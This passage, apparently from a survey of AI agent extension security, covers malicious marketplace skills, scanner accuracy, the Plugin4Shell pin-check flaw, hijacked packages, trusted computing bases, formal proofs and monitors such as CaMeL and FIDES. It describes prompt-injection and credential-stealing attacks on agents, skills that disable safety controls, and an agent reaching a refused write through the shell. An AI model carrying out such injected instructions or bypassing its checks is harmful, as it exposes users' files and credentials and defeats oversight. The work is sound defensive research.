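In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether suspicious skills were malicious or just careless. They collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026 and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran each of these in an isolated container with decoy credentials and recorded its network traffic and system calls. Of the 762 that showed warning signs, two researchers confirmed 157 as malicious after reviewing the code and logs. One actor, who used templates to imitate known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the malicious skills. The marketplaces removed all 157.

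A third audit, *MalSkills* (2026), covered seven registries. Its scanner flagged 620 skills, and reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious.

| Audit | Skills examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Any weakness, according to patterns and a language model | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour at run time, confirmed by hand | 157 (0.16%) |
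| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | Malicious content, confirmed by hand after a scan | 400 (0.27%) |

The two lower rates are probably underestimates. Liu, Chen and colleagues stopped each run after 60 seconds and did not run skills that matched no pattern, so they would have missed an attack that waited longer or used unfamiliar wording. However, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 157 confirmed cases and kept the label "malicious" for only 95. It classified the others as benign, risky without malicious intent, or unclear.

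Malicious skills can reach many people even when they are rare, because attackers publish them in bulk. In the ClawHavoc campaign, which came to light in February 2026, attackers distributed hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 confirmed malicious skills from ClawHub, all from 50 accounts. After Yang and colleagues removed copies with identical files, 193 remained, so a count of malicious skills can greatly overstate the number of distinct attacks.

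Most attackers seem to want what a developer's account can reach. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorted 82 malicious skills by goal and found that credential theft and malicious installers were most common. The installers contained a hidden setup step that ran outside code with the user's rights. Less common skills disabled safety controls or intercepted the user's messages.

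### What scanners catch

Several marketplaces scan skills automatically. Of the 400 malicious skills in *MalSkills*, 262 were in three registries, including ClawHub, that already claimed to scan skills this way.

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Some use only fixed rules, while others also use a language model to judge what a skill does. The table gives four of their results, two of which used Qwen3.6 as the language model.

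| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rule engine | 7.4% | 0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

The figure for ClawHub's engine makes the marketplace look worse than it is. Yang and colleagues counted only "malicious" verdicts, not the milder "suspicious" ones, and ClawHub also uses other scanners and human moderators. No marketplace in the study used skill-vetter, which had the best overall result.

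Even with that result, most alarms in a real marketplace would be false. If 270 of 100,000 skills were malicious, the rate that *MalSkills* found, a scan with skill-vetter's accuracy would catch about 251 of them and block about 6,280 harmless ones, so only one blocked skill in 26 would be malicious. The true proportion could be higher, because some of the harmless skills in the test looked unusually suspicious. But NVIDIA's skillspector, one of the scanners on ClawHub, already advises against installing 45.8% of the skills it has examined. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that users learn to ignore a system that warns about everything.

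Many false alarms occurred because scanners treated sensitive operations as inherently malicious. One skill for making phone calls was flagged for sending an API key back to the service that had issued it, which is how the service identifies its customers. In 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across three models, the scanner detected the malicious content but classified it as harmless or outside its task. Yang and colleagues improved most of skill-vetter's results by rewriting its instructions, so at least some of these mistakes are correctable.

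A clean scan shows only that one scanner found no problem in one version of a skill, and the content can change afterwards. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports an experiment from June 2026 in which the security company AIR published a skill that directed agents to an outside web page. A scanner that reads only the package cannot assess what its author later puts on such a page. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, but it was launching its own skill marketplace at the time, and nobody else has confirmed the number. The Hacker News (2026) recommends checking what a skill links to and scanning again after every change.

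Attackers have also changed the skills themselves after gaining users. On skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel, researchers at Zenity Labs found harmless-looking copies of real skills that later became credential stealers. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports more than 1.7 million installations for one family of these skills. This is a count of downloads, so the number of victims may be far smaller.

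### Version pins and Plugin4Shell

A user or marketplace can prevent such a change by pinning an extension to a reviewed version. The pin contains a hash, a short value computed from the content, and in practice any change to the content produces a different hash. Pinning works only if the agent checks the content it received against this hash.

In May 2026, AIR found that four coding agents did not make that comparison. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI each requested the pinned version from git, the version control program, but did not check that git had delivered it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin still appeared correct. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

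The attack could succeed even if a reviewer had approved the plugin, the marketplace had pinned it, and the user had installed it as intended. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the substituted code could reach existing installations without any action by the user. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the flaw depended on ambiguous names that GitHub rejects but Bitbucket and privately run git servers allow. Gemini CLI had the same gap through a different mechanism.

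AIR informed the vendors in June. By 18 September 2026, they had responded as follows.

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had not released a fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product without fixing it and told users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which does not use this pinning system |

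AIR has a commercial interest here too, but the fixes by Anthropic and OpenAI support its account of the flaw. Its estimates of scale are harder to check. It says that attackers had taken over 925 skills from their original maintainers and that those skills reached 134,000 agents. A pin should contain this kind of takeover, but a marketplace cannot guarantee that protection by itself because the check has to run in the agent. The agent's download and update code is therefore part of the TCB for the property that only reviewed plugin code runs.

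A verified pin shows that the code is the code someone reviewed, but not that the review was good. It does not cover instructions or programs that the extension fetches while running, and it delays security fixes until someone approves the new version. Users should also check what "pinning" means in a given product. OpenAI's *Build plugins* describes pinning a marketplace to a git reference, and one of its example commands uses the branch "main", which does not fix the content because a branch normally moves with each new change.

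### Instructions to install packages that did not exist

Agents also install unreviewed, unpinned software because a company's documentation tells them to. Many websites now publish files named llms.txt or llms-full.txt, which describe the site for language models. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes a report on an Israeli startup's study of these files. The startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies, and found 8,265 such files. Of these, 120, each on a different site, referred to unregistered software packages or domain names. The Bosnian news site Mondo reports 227 affected commands.

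Anyone can register an unclaimed name on a public package index and upload code under it. The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included Claude, Codex and Hermes. The experiment shows that agents in real companies ran the code, but not how often agents do so, because nobody knows how many read the files and declined to install anything.

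Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguishes this from prompt injection. The company can write the instruction in good faith, and it becomes dangerous when someone else claims the name, so a filter for malicious instructions would have little to detect. This had already happened in one case. Documentation from the company Clerk recommended an unregistered package, and someone claimed the name and used it for real malware. Clerk later corrected the problem, and it is unknown whether the malware infected anyone.

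A harness could refuse to install packages outside an approved list, or ask the user before adding a new one. Neither requires the harness to judge the documentation. But asking the user helps only if they check who owns the package name, because the command itself looks normal.

### Signatures and Microsoft's agent framework

A digital signature lets a program verify that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed the file since. Signatures help against impostors, but they would not have helped much against the November 2026 attack on Microsoft's agent-framework, because the attacker published through Microsoft's own account.

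Agent-framework is an open-source Python package for building agents. On 17 November, someone uploaded two malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, to PyPI, the main public index for Python software. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the security companies StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket detected and analysed them. The malicious code ran whenever Python started in the affected environment, even if no program used the framework. Because both versions loaded the genuine 1.26.0 core, the framework kept working normally.

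The code collected passwords, keys and access tokens from files and from the environment variables of up to 300 other processes. It also tried to request new tokens from cloud services, but StepSecurity could not confirm that any request succeeded. Replacing stored passwords is therefore not enough, because tokens the services have already issued may remain valid.

PyPI blocked the first version after 31 minutes. The attacker still had access to the account and uploaded a second version two minutes later, which stayed up for about eight minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates about 150 downloads from the project's average rate, but nobody has published an actual count. Microsoft closed the source repository as a precaution, and ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that at the end of November the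 company could not say when the repository would reopen.

IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* confirms that both versions came from the genuine publisher and argues that lock files, which record the exact versions a project uses, would not have protected anyone. That seems too strong, because a project that installed from a lock file listing version 1.26.0 would have kept the clean version until somebody updated the file to a malicious one.

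The same thing had happened to another Microsoft package, durabletask, in May. An attacker used real publishing credentials to upload three malicious versions, and StepSecurity found no matching releases or automated builds in Microsoft's public repository. SANS Internet Storm Center points out that an upload from a legitimate account is not necessarily legitimate. Checking that each package came from an expected build could have exposed the durabletask uploads. But this check verifies only how a package was built, so an attacker who can alter the source or the build can still pass it.

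Signing for agent plugins has the same limit. Socket reports that Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents includes plugin signing. Signing can stop a stranger from altering a plugin in transit, but the plugin may already be malicious or vulnerable when its author signs it.

In the agent-framework case, what was stolen depended on what the Python process could reach. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that teams should use an internal store of approved packages, delete build environments after each job, let credentials expire within an hour and block connections to unapproved destinations. The last three measures work even when a malicious package comes from a trusted publisher and passes every inspection.

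### Permission manifests

A permission manifest lists the rights an extension needs, such as reading files or running shell commands. Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend manifests based on capabilities, because users accept a whole skill without knowing what it will do. They call this the consent gap. They cite a demonstration in which researchers at Cato CTRL disguised a skill as a tool for making animated images. Once the user had approved it, the skill could download and run ransomware without another permission prompt.

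A manifest by itself shows only what its author declared. A reviewer can use it to question any permission that the task does not seem to need, but even honest authors make mistakes in their manifests. Yang and colleagues attributed some false alarms to differences between declared and actual behaviour. Of these, 43% involved a real difference, such as overstated functions or needlessly broad permissions, and in another 18% the skill had no explicit declaration. A marketplace that treated every mismatch as malicious would block many harmless skills.

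A manifest limits an extension only if something outside the extension enforces it. For a skill, the harness would have to apply the limits to every tool call made on the skill's behalf, and a sandbox would have to apply them to any script the skill starts. A plugin that runs in the harness process can bypass checks in that process, so its manifest cannot be enforced unless the plugin runs in a separate process. A manifest that lists general permission to run shell commands may be accurate, but it hardly restricts the skill.

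## The case for a small trusted computing base

A single plugin in the harness process, background updater or careless setting can expose a user's files. Security engineers try to keep the number of such components small because each addition raises the chance that at least one will fail.

### An upper bound on failure

Choose a security property and a period, say a year. Suppose the TCB has n components, and let pᵢ be the chance that component i fails during the year in a way that could break the property. The property holds as long as every component in the TCB works, so it can fail only if at least one of them does. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Hence

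P(the property fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The chance that at least one component fails is at most the sum of the components' individual chances of failing, even if the failures are related, such as when two components use the same faulty library. For ten components with a 1% chance each, this bound is 10%. The actual chance is 9.6% if the failures are independent, and lower if they tend to coincide.

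An engineer can lower the bound by removing a component from the TCB or by making one less likely to fail. Shortening a component's code usually makes it less likely to fail. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites estimates of 0.5 to 6 bugs per thousand lines of code. Even at the lowest rate, the Linux kernel, which then had 26 million lines, would contain about 13,000 bugs and the Windows kernel about 30,000, while a 9,000-line kernel would contain four or five. Most bugs don't affect security, so these figures are useful mainly for comparison.

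The bound also implies that trimming code is a waste of effort when a property depends on the model resisting attacks that often succeed. The memory attack by Huang and colleagues succeeded end to end in roughly 40% of attempts on OpenClaw. A failure rate that high dominates the sum, so halving the harness's code hardly changes it.

The chances also change as attackers' tools improve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which models had to rediscover 21 known bugs in four open-source projects without being told which rule the code broke. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models recognized some of the older bugs from training, but the trend was the same for the nine bugs that no model recognized. Sonnet found none of those, Opus found one and Mythos found five.

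In separate tests, Anthropic's researchers used models to find new bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, part of the Linux kernel and Caliptra, which checks a chip's firmware before it runs. Many systems have all of these in their TCB. Defenders can use the same models to fix bugs first, but they have to do so for every component they rely on, because an attacker needs only one bug that they missed.

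### From microkernels to seL4

In a monolithic kernel such as Linux, device drivers, file systems and network code all run in the processor's privileged mode. A fault in any of them can bypass every protection on the machine. A microkernel keeps only basic mechanisms in privileged mode, such as memory management and messages between processes. Everything else runs as ordinary processes called servers, each with only the rights its job requires, so a network driver can reach the network card but not the disk.

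Biggs and colleagues trace the idea to Per Brinch Hansen's Nucleus of 1970. In 1981 John Rushby proposed a minimal "separation kernel" meant mainly to isolate subsystems from one another, and the Orange Book soon made minimizing the TCB a requirement. Microkernels were popular in the 1980s, but they were slow. A program that asks a monolithic kernel for a service switches into privileged mode and back. With a microkernel, the program and the server each make that switch, and the processor also switches between the two processes twice. IBM lost about $2 billion on a microkernel system called Workplace OS, and some researchers concluded that the design was inherently slow.

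Jochen Liedtke's L4 kernel showed in 1993 that a microkernel can be fast. On an L4 kernel, a message to a server and back takes about 500 to 800 processor cycles. That is a fraction of a microsecond, far less than most services take to handle a request. L4 kernels also stayed small, growing from 6,000 to 9,000 lines of code in twenty years.

The 9,000-line seL4 kernel grants access through capabilities. Its developers proved that the code meets its specification, then used that result to prove that the kernel enforces confidentiality and integrity. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At the same rate, a proof for the Linux kernel would take about 60,000 person-years. That estimate is crude, and probably too low because parts of a large kernel interact, but it explains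 why only very small kernels had such proofs.

Biggs and colleagues then tried to measure how much a small kernel improves security. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that had a "critical" rating in late 2017 and asked what an attacker could have done with each on a hypothetical system that provides Linux's functions on top of seL4. They judged the effect on an imagined bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and the display. Two of the researchers classified each vulnerability separately, and the third settled disagreements. They excluded three vulnerabilities that lacked enough information, which left 112.

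| Effect on the application | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the faulty code would run outside the kernel with few rights | 33 | 29% |
| None, provided the kernel has a correctness proof | 12 | 11% |
| It could lose a service, such as networking | 19 | 17% |
| It could lose confidentiality or integrity, but the attacker would not control the whole system | 43 | 38% |
| The same as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

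One of the 33 was in a driver for wireless peripherals. On Linux, an attacker could use a crafted network packet to crash the kernel or run code with full kernel privileges. On the hypothetical system, the same packet would compromise a server that can communicate with the Wi-Fi server and do little else.

Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical and that the monolithic design is flawed. The direction of the result is convincing, but its size is less certain. Heiser, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the seL4 proof. The study assumes that applications protect themselves against faulty servers, for example by encrypting their files, but few do. It also counts only flaws that Linux had, so the table omits any new flaws a microkernel system might introduce. For someone worried about stolen files, the 38% in the fourth row may include the cases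 that matter.

### One property in four arrangements

A developer running an agent on a laptop may want to ensure that no file outside the workspace (the project's directory) leaves the machine. When the model runs on a provider's servers, the harness sends the model's input there, so this property fails as soon as an outside file enters that input, even if the agent does nothing else with the file.

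The security of every arrangement depends on the hardware, the firmware, the host's kernel and the programs with administrator rights. It also depends on the user's other programs, because a faulty browser extension could upload a private file even without an agent. The table shows what the agent adds to this list.

| Where the agent runs | What else must work | What can fail without breaking the property |
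|---|---|---|
| Directly under the user's account | The model, the harness, every plugin, and every program the agent starts | Nothing on the agent's side |
| In a container that holds only the workspace | The container software and its settings | The model, the harness, the plugins and all other programs in the container |
| In a virtual machine that holds only the workspace | The hypervisor, its virtual devices and its settings | The same, and also the virtual machine's own kernel |
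| In the same virtual machine, with an external monitor that holds the credentials | Everything in the previous row, plus the monitor, its policy and its store of credentials | The same, even if the agent tries to misuse an account |

A container is a group of processes that use the host's kernel but can access only the files and processes assigned to them. The kernel was already in the TCB when the agent ran under the user's account, but an attacker who controlled the agent had no reason to attack it, because the agent could already open any of the user's files. With the container, the kernel is the main barrier, and recent exploits show that attackers can get through it. The container helps because it removes the model from the TCB, and the model probably had the largest term in the sum.

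A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides the physical machine. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, which typically offers far fewer operations than a full kernel. On a laptop, the hypervisor usually depends on the host's kernel, which therefore remains in the TCB.

The monitor makes the TCB larger, and the user could leave it out if this property were the only concern and the agent needed no accounts. But suppose a tool server on the host lets the agent look up the user's calendar and can also open files. If the virtual machine contains the server's access token, the agent can request a private file. The monitor prevents this by keeping the token and passing on only calendar lookups, though a bug in the tool server might still leak a file.

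None of the three isolated arrangements covers what happens to the workspace afterwards. The agent can write to the workspace, and if the developer later runs a script from there outside the sandbox, it runs with the developer's rights. The property therefore also depends on how the developer, and tools such as code editors, treat files the agent has changed.

### Can the agent's core be trusted if the model is not?

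Researchers disagree about which of these components an agent's TCB should contain. Deng and colleagues include the model's weights and OpenClaw's core, which manages memory, plans tasks and directs their execution. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system and the harness to the kernel, which must check that user's requests.

In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) also distrusts the model. Zhang's system, PunkGo, puts a small kernel between the agent and its actions. The kernel checks each action against declared limits and records it in a tamper-evident log. Zhang criticizes AIOS, an earlier research system, for making the language model the TCB. PunkGo trusts the kernel, the hardware and a standard hash function. It doesn't protect against someone with administrator rights on the host, who could stop the kernel and rewrite the log. Zhang calls the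 kernel "verified", but the paper contains proof sketches and tests, and lists a machine-checked proof as future work.

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a larger security layer around the agent. They exclude the agent, its model and its application code from the TCB and describe all three as things to contain.

| Account | Trusted | Not trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | The agent's core, the model's weights, the systems that run the model, the host and its hardware | Plugins and outside content |
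| Pirch and colleagues | The harness, if it does a kernel's job | The model |
| Zhang | PunkGo's kernel, the hardware and a hash function | Agents, models, tools and the network |
| Zou and colleagues | The security layer, including an identity registry and part of the host's kernel | The agent, its model and its application code |

A core can act on a model's output and still be trustworthy, just as an operating system's kernel can act on requests from untrusted programs. If the core checks each tool call against rules that the model cannot change, it can preserve a security property whatever the model outputs, which keeps the model out of the TCB for that property. A core that carries out every well-formed tool call leaves the model in the TCB for any property that a tool call can break.

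By this test, OpenClaw's core is not a minimal TCB for the user's files. The core relies on the model for planning, and a model with intact weights can still follow an injected instruction. Pirch and colleagues' account fits the attacks better, but it describes what a harness should do. In the four agents they studied, no privilege boundary protects the file rules from the code that processes outside input.

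A core can also check only part of a call. For example, it may allow email only to a fixed list of colleagues but let the model write the text. The model is then outside the TCB for the property "no email goes to strangers" but inside it for "no email contains a private key". A developer who calls the model untrusted should therefore say for which properties.

### Less code or less authority

Moving code out of the core helps only if the code also loses authority, so counting lines can mislead an engineer about how much a smaller core achieves. One of the Linux vulnerabilities that Biggs and colleagues studied was in a touchscreen driver. On a microkernel, the driver would run outside the kernel but would still need access to a shared connection inside the phone, through which an attacker could replace the unsigned firmware. The attacker would then be in control before the kernel started,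 so even a perfect proof of the kernel's correctness would not help.

Some agent software also divides its code into modules without separating their privileges. AIOS is presented as a kernel with system calls, but Zou and colleagues point out that agents hosted on its server share the server's memory and can skip those calls. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its main policy engine as a library inside the agent's process, where a compromised agent could change the policy.

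Small agents can have the same problem. Pirch and colleagues describe a group of agents, including Nanobot, whose developers deliberately keep the code short. Short code is easier to audit, but it doesn't by itself isolate anything. Nanobot is one of the four agents whose file checks have no privilege boundary around them. A program of a few thousand lines can do as much damage as one of a million if both run with the full rights of the user's account.

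A few lines can also affect security more than the rest of a system. The flaw in Caliptra's firmware update procedure could have allowed a chip to run unchecked firmware. In Zou and colleagues' design, a single signing key certifies every agent's identity, so whoever steals it can impersonate any agent. In a container, one line of configuration may share the whole home directory instead of just the project. An audit should therefore begin with what each component can do, and use the component's size to estimate how hard it will be to check.

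A TCB can also work exactly as designed and enforce the wrong policy. If the developer makes the entire home directory the workspace, the sandbox protects nothing of value, although no component has failed. The property that the user cares about then needs another term in the bound:

P(the user's property fails) ≤ P(the policy is wrong) + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

Shrinking the TCB does not reduce this extra term and may increase it. A simple monitor that recognizes only directories and network addresses cannot express "send this invoice but not the others", so the user has to grant a broader right than the task needs. A monitor with finer rules can express the distinction, but it contains more code, and the user has to write more rules and get them right. Zou and colleagues assume a correct policy throughout and acknowledge that they have not worked out who would write it.

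### AgentKernel's large base

AgentKernel shows how a security layer can itself grow large. It checks agents' identities, filters what reaches the model, labels what enters memory and controls what tools do. For a tool call t, it computes a list of allowed system calls, Allow(t), from the agent's rights, the tool's declared permissions and the labels on the data involved. It installs that list in the Linux kernel before the tool starts. Zou and colleagues intend this to guarantee that every system call by the tool, or by any process it starts, is in Allow(t).

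This combines the security layer's information about a call's origin with the kernel's control over what the tool then does. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the list, and one of the steps that produce the list uses a language model to judge whether an action is acceptable. If an outsider's text misleads this model, the list may be too broad, and the kernel will still enforce it. Another language model screens incoming content.

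Zou and colleagues admit that these classifiers are part of the TCB and that nobody has established how well they resist attack in this role. They also describe the TCB as large and not minimized. It includes the registry that certifies identities, the AgentKernel software, three adapters that connect it to models, tools and storage, the classifiers, cryptographic code, and eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after a verifier has checked them. Anthropic's researchers found a new bug in that verifier. Whether the bug would affect AgentKernel is unknown, but AgentKernel is exposed to flaws in the software it depends on.

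The design also depends on the agent having no way to reach models, tools and files except through the adapters. If a developer leaves an old access token where the agent can read it, the agent can bypass them. Zou and colleagues leave preventing this to whoever installs the system. They have not yet produced machine-checked proofs or thorough measurements of AgentKernel's security and speed, so it is best read as a proposal.

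A classifier does not have to be in the TCB for every property, though. Suppose fixed rules produce a list of allowed operations and the classifier can only remove items from it. Even if the classifier fails, the agent can perform only the operations on that list, so any property that the fixed rules guarantee still holds. A wrong refusal would stop useful work, but it would not leak a file. Zou and colleagues suggest something similar when they ask whether the fixed checks could be sufficient without the language model. Some properties, such as "the agent does only what the user meant", have no fixed rule to enforce them, and for those the classifier remains a trusted component with a substantial chance of failure.

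### The falling cost of proof

A proof can reduce a component's term in the bound to almost nothing, but until recently proofs took too much work for all but a few projects. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published machine-checked proofs, written by Claude, for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this with the years of expert effort such work used to require.

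Claude started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs. Such a test can find an input that causes a crash, but it cannot show that no such input exists. Claude turned existing tests into mathematical statements about every permitted input and then proved them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover inputs under 64 MB. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports their total length.

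The work also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the fixed code.

The library proofs took much less effort than seL4's 20 person-years, but they establish a different kind of property. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while the library proofs show that certain test programs don't crash, though those programs could still give wrong answers. The library proofs apply to single-threaded programs built for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux. An agent's monitor with the same kind of proof would not crash on a strange request, but it might still approve a request it should refuse.

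In a closer comparison, an AI tool verified the messaging app Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, according to Inc. Russia, while a similar job had previously taken three specialists five months. At that price, a project could afford to prove far more than crash safety for a monitor of a few thousand lines. Agenra, a monitor for agents, already has a verified core.

The argument for a small TCB also applies to the AI that writes these proofs. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof. The TCB therefore includes the checker but not the model. Mathematicians accept Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same basis, although at 17 million lines it is too long for anyone to read.

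Checkers have bugs too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of Lean, the checker used for that proof, in several programming languages, so that one version can catch another's mistakes. If two versions each had a 1% chance of accepting a false proof, and their bugs were independent, the chance that both would accept it would be 0.01%. The second version lowers the risk instead of raising it because a false proof passes only if both versions accept it.

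Engineers can also remove the compiler from the TCB by proving facts about the compiled program instead of its source code. The proofs for the 123 libraries do this, as does a proof by the security companies Zellic and V12 for a complete Linux process on x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says that this greatly reduces what people have to trust. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that it helps but considers what people must still trust huge, since a mistake in the mathematical model of the processor or of Linux could invalidate the result. Keles also notes that seL4 had bugs despite its proof, and wants people to stop calling software "verified" without naming the properties proved.

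*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the harder part. Anthropic's test with the 21 known bugs supports this. Claude Mythos 5's informal correctness proofs exposed eight of the bugs when the model had to infer what rule the code should follow, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on the seL4 proof, warn that developers who let AI write the specification as well may gain a false sense of security.

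For an agent, someone would have to define exactly what "no file outside the workspace leaves the machine" means. The definition would have to cover copies, the model's summaries of private files, and scripts the developer runs a week later. If it omits one of these, a proof checker will still accept a correct proof of the weaker property.

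## Reference monitors outside the model

The easiest way to give an agent a security rule is to write it in the prompt, for example "never open files outside the project". Li and colleagues graded eleven kinds of defence, including prompt rules, against Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor.

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt; markers around outside text | No | No | No |
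| Training the model to rank instructions or to separate them from data | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks, label tracking, capability checks and proactive monitoring outside the model | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Constraint languages, formal policy engines and host sandboxes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule in the prompt is not always invoked, because the model may not follow it. It is not tamper-proof, because an attacker's text in the same input can override it, however carefully someone words the rule or trains the model. Nor can anyone verify it, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour cannot be fully inspected.

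The last column applies a looser standard than Anderson's. Li and colleagues ask whether someone can check the policy in advance, while Anderson wanted the whole mechanism to be small enough to analyse. A sandbox that relies on the Linux kernel passes their test but would fail Anderson's.

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Craft to Kernel*, measured how much a check outside the model can help. The guardrails that come with OpenClaw and NanoBot stopped fewer than 9% of unsafe operations in tests with hidden instructions. Arbiter-K, a kernel that labels each tool call and checks it before it runs, stopped between 76% and 95%. On NanoBot, it wrongly stopped fewer than 6% of harmless operations. It still missed 5% to 24% of unsafe operations, and a monitor can only stop what its labels and rules identify.

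A check outside the model also fails if the agent can act by a path that avoids it, as when Gemini CLI's file tool refused a write and the same write succeeded through the shell. Some monitors outside the agent, such as Claude Code's auto mode and Codex CLI's reviewer, themselves use a language model to judge proposed actions. Li and colleagues tested each with five kinds of broken model reply, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection, and both blocked the action every time. With a working model, they approved 44 of 45 harmless actions. But both read the text of the proposed action, which the agent writes. Codex CLI's reviewer also reads the agent's justification, and its verdict goes into a file that the agent can change. The tests show that both monitors fail safely, but Li and colleagues didn't try to talk either one into approving something harmful, so the tests don't show whether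 they resist attack.

### CaMeL: planning without reading

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans and requests tool calls but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the data but has no tools and can only return values. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which adds code to this pattern.

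Suppose a user asks CaMeL to pay the invoice in the latest email. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the amount and the account number, and calls the payment tool. An interpreter runs the program and gives the extraction step to the quarantined model. A sentence in the email cannot add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the email.

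The email can still supply a false account number. *SPA* (2026) points out that this attack needs no instruction, since the agent carries out the steps the user wanted but the money goes to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore also labels values by origin and checks the labels before sensitive calls. A policy could block any payment to an account number taken from an email, but that would also block payment of legitimate invoices.

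Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways for a secret to leak past CaMeL's labels. First, when a program changes a variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if that branch runs. If the program skips the branch, the variable stays public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the branch didn't run. Second, an ordinary Python loop restarts the interpreter after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and nothing tracks the loop or limits how often it repeats.

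An outsider would have trouble exploiting either gap, because the planner that writes the programs doesn't read outside text. The gaps matter more if the labels must be reliable for any program the planner might write. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language in which every value carries a label through every step. They proved in Lean that secrets cannot influence public results, apart from what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. On banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

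*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Combining these tasks with hidden instructions gives 629 attacked cases. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks and 195 of the attacked cases. SecureClaw's own design completed 59 ordinary tasks and 356 attacked cases, though CaMeL had the best security result in the comparison. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) has since extended CaMeL to groups of agents.

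### FIDES: labels on data

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label with two parts. One part records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists who may read it. When data from two sources goes into one result, FIDES combines their labels:

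(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i, R₁ ∩ R₂),

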